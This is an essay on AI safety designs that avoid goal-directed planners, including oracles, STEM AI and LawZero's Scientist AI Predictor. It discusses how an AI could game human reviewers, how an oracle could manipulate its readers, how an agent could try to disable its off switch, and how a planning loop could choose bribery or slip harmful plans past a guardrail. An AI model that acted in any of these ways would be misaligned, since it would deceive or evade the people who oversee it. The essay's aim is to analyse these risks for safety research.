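In the 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argue for leaving models of people out of AI systems. They use "human model" to mean anything in a system that predicts human preferences, judgements or behaviour, such as a network trained to predict which outcomes people would approve of.

Kumar and Garrabrant's first concern is how to check a system's work. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and human reviewers examine the design before anyone builds it. An AI that knows what reviewers like can produce a design that looks better than it is. Kumar and Garrabrant compare such an AI to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject.

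Suppose half of an AI's designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Then 90% of the approved designs are good. If the AI learns what reviewers look for, and they then approve 60% of its bad designs, the share of approved designs that are good falls to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 60%.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about bugs. If a programmer gets a plus or minus sign wrong, a system may pursue the opposite of its intended goal, which is much worse if that goal was to satisfy human preferences than if it was to solve puzzles. A system with a good psychological model of its operators can also predict which loopholes they will overlook. More speculatively, a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

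In 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a proposal along these lines called STEM AI. Developers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use tools for inspecting networks to check that it models nothing else. The system could still be very valuable, for example for working out how proteins fold. It could be an agentic planner with advanced capabilities, but it would lack strategic awareness.

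Hubinger saw several problems with this. A system that models only technical subjects might still build a second system that models people. STEM AI also couldn't help with research on making AI safe for people, because its safety depends on not modeling them. It might therefore speed up the invention of dangerous technology, including more powerful AI, without making that AI safer.

### Does removed knowledge stay removed?

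It is hard to keep a system from modeling people, because most work that people want done involves them. Kumar and Garrabrant admit that even their transit problem is hard to specify without describing the passengers. They add that abstract puzzles reveal something about whoever designed them. A set of bridge designs would likewise show roughly how heavy people's vehicles are and how much they worry about collapses. Human supervision also becomes harder, because a system may learn about its supervisors from their corrections.

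A capable system might also infer what its developers left out. In 2024, Johannes Treutlein, Dami Choi and colleagues trained language models on the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The models could then identify the unnamed city as Paris, though no training example stated this. Such inferences were unreliable, especially in smaller models. The models had also learned about Paris before the experiment, so they only had to recognise it. A system never trained on information about people would have to infer that they exist, which is presumably much harder.

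The best evidence on filtering comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text that might help someone make a biological weapon, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on the remaining data. The models knew much less about such weapons but did no worse on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. Filtering withstood this more than ten times as well as existing safeguards added after training.

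Removing knowledge that a model already has is harder. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested several methods for making models forget facts. When they retrained the models on some of the forgotten facts, the models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on other facts that could not be inferred from the first set. Most of the knowledge had apparently remained in the weights.

Filtering knowledge out of the training data can keep it out of a model's weights fairly well. But O'Brien and colleagues' models could still use the missing information when it appeared in their prompts, so an agent with a search engine could look it up and use it.

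People are also much harder to filter out of training data than biological weapons. Few documents explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but nearly every document has a human author and human readers. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest training AI in computer-generated virtual worlds instead, which would avoid much of this problem. However, leading AI systems still get most of their general knowledge from human writing.

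Even a successful filter might not be enough, since the agent in DeepMind's small test world had an incentive to disable its off switch despite having no model of the people who installed it. But a planner without a model of people would be much worse at deceiving them.

### Oracles

An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions, but its answers can still affect the world through the people who read them. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an oracle trying to be accurate over the long term might try to make the world more predictable. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose and then plays badly to make sure of it.

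Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed two remedies in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). One is the *counterfactual oracle*, which gets a reward only when nobody reads its answer. For example, software might hide 1% of the answers at random, wait to see what happens, and score the hidden answers for accuracy. The oracle's expected reward for an answer *a* is then

0.01 × E[accuracy of *a* | nobody reads *a*] + 0.99 × 0.

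The oracle gains nothing by manipulating its readers, because it is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer. Its best strategy is to give the answer that would be correct if nobody read it. People can use the 99% of answers that they do read, but those answers don't account for how the world would react to them. If the oracle predicts that a bank will survive the year, it is ignoring any panic that its own forecast might cause.

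The other remedy is a *low-bandwidth oracle*, which can only choose from a short list of answers. A choice among eight options conveys just three bits of information, which leaves little room for manipulation.

Both designs are meant for an oracle that may be a planner choosing its answers to get a reward, which Carlsmith's definition allows. They are intended to make manipulation useless or impossible for such an oracle.

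### How Scientist AI should work

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build what he calls Scientist AI, a predictor whose answers serve no objective. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, to develop it, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*.

The central component is a network called the Predictor, which takes a statement and estimates the probability that it is true. A language model, by contrast, may learn to imitate the goals of the people who wrote its training text. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the following design:

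1. Software labels the training data with its sources. "The Earth is flat" becomes a record that a certain person wrote this on a certain date. Only things like direct measurements, program outputs and proofs enter as plain facts.
2. The Predictor learns to explain these records. One possible explanation for someone's claim is that it is true, and another might be that the person had a reason to lie.
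3. Training rewards the Predictor only for fitting a fixed set of data. Its developers can't reward it for what happens after it gives an answer, or choose between versions of it on that basis. This requirement is called *consequence invariance*.
4. Before releasing an answer, a guardrail asks the Predictor how much the release would increase the risk of some harm that the designers have specified.

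A second component can suggest explanations for the Predictor to assess. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that this component doesn't have to be neutral, because the Predictor checks what it produces.

The guardrail compares two interventional predictions. If *H* is the harm, it calculates

logit P(*H* | do(release)) − logit P(*H* | do(withhold)),

where logit *p* is the logarithm of the odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor thinks there is a 55% chance that it would, and a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm. Suppose the risk without an answer is 2%. Releasing the answer would then raise the odds of harm from 1:49 to 3:7, a factor of 21, and the formula gives ln 21, or about 3. If that is above the designers'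 threshold, the guardrail withholds the answer.

An observational prediction would mislead here, because people who ask about toxins may be more dangerous than average whether or not they get an answer.

The finished Predictor might well be able to answer Carlsmith's two test questions, about gaining computing power and stopping people from switching it off. But it shouldn't choose its answers for their effects. It would therefore have part (a) of his gloss, a model of how actions lead to outcomes, but not part (b), the use of that model to select actions.

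### Could the Predictor acquire goals by accident?

The 2026 safety case by Bengio and colleagues tries to limit the chance that training will produce a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that adds more than an acceptable amount of risk even with the guardrail in place. Its main result is

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*.

The researchers group randomly initialised Predictors by how well they fit the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply any group's share. The researchers argue that *C* should be small because nothing in training rewards a Predictor for causing harm.

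They argue that *R* should be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Suppose a chatbot could seriously damage the mental health of 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 of its messages to each of them. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 errors occurring would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

This number is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume that the errors are independent. But the example makes the risk look much smaller than it may be, because neural networks often repeat the same mistake. A Predictor that had wrongly learned that friendly conversations are harmless might make all 10,000 errors for that reason, without having any goal.

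Bengio and colleagues say that neither *C* nor *R* can be calculated directly in practice. Experiments could show that *R* is too large but couldn't prove that it is small enough. The theorem also doesn't help if the training data contain too little information to reveal a danger.

Much of the system also has not been built yet. The safety case describes what the labelling software must do but doesn't provide a complete algorithm, and it leaves tests of several key assumptions to future work. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that LawZero was evaluating each component at increasing scales.

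### A predictor in a loop is a planner

Even if the Predictor has no goals, a programmer could turn it into a planner with a short loop:

1. List some possible actions.
2. For each action *a*, ask the Predictor for P(goal | do(*a*)).
3. Carry out the action with the highest probability.
4. Add what happened to the next question, and repeat.

The Predictor supplies the model and the loop selects the actions, so together they meet Carlsmith's definition. The combined system would also have the Predictor's knowledge of people and institutions. If a company gave the combined system the goal of raising profits, and the Predictor correctly forecast that bribing a regulator would work best, the loop would choose bribery without the Predictor ever giving a deceptive answer.

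Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent, deliberately or by accident, by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve a goal and then doing it. The 2026 safety case doesn't cover agents built on the Predictor.

The goals of such an agent would be in code that people can read and audit. This would be an improvement on a language model, whose goals, if it has any, may be hidden in its weights. But Carlsmith's argument doesn't require hidden goals, because an objective such as "raise profits" is flawed even when everyone can read it.

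Proponents mainly reply that the guardrail can check every action the loop proposes. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch, where the Predictor would first forecast the likely consequences. The paper recommends combining such forecasts with independent verification and operational controls. A guardrail that covered corruption should block the bribe.

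How well this works depends on the definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition able to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They add that theirs needn't be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail, not the Predictor's training. That is reasonable for a system that answers people's questions, but the loop searches for actions that score well and pass the guardrail, so it optimises against the definition. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000, and the loop considers 50,000 harmful plans, about 50 will get through. The loop will then choose one of them if it has a higher predicted profit than any harmless plan.

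The 2025 paper proposes blocking an action if it would be harmful under any plausible interpretation of the safety rules. This should catch many loopholes, though it would also block some useful actions. It wouldn't help when the Predictor is wrong about what an action will do.

Small risks can also add up. If each of 50 actions raises the log-odds of a disaster by 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. A risk of 1 in 10,000 becomes about 1.5%, even if no single action comes near the threshold. The safety case acknowledges this problem and suggests setting a total risk budget for a series of releases.

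LawZero could also restrict what people may ask. Fornasiere and colleagues think a public version might be safe if users could ask only for facts, and not about the behaviour of agents. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude most questions about business or politics and leave users with something closer to STEM AI. It also wouldn't stop someone with their own copy of the Predictor from removing the restrictions. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that technical measures alone can't deal with misuse or with users who build agents, and called for laws and international treaties as well.

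### What each approach gives up

A narrow planner can act without waiting for people, but only on tasks that don't require understanding people. It might control a chemical process, for example, but couldn't run the company that owns the plant. Scientist AI could advise on almost anything but would leave the decisions to someone else.

Relying on people to carry out what a system suggests may be only a small drawback in research. Bengio and colleagues describe a cycle in which Scientist AI proposes theories and suggests the experiments most likely to distinguish between them, and people carry out the experiments. The drawback is much larger for work that requires thousands of quick decisions, and a company doing such work would have a strong incentive to add a loop that lets the system act on its own.

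The two approaches also fail differently. A narrow planner may learn about people from its tools or its work without anyone deciding that it should. Scientist AI becomes a planner when someone connects its answers to actions, which overseers can more easily notice and forbid. Removing the planner therefore seems the better strategy, if the Predictor is as free of goals as its designers hope. Developers could also combine the two approaches, and Bengio and colleagues suggest using Scientist AI to check the actions of narrow agents.

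Neither approach prevents harm that doesn't involve power-seeking. A narrow biology model could help a terrorist design a virus, and a faulty controller could cut off a town's electricity in a storm. These dangers may be very serious, but Carlsmith did not intend his argument to cover them.
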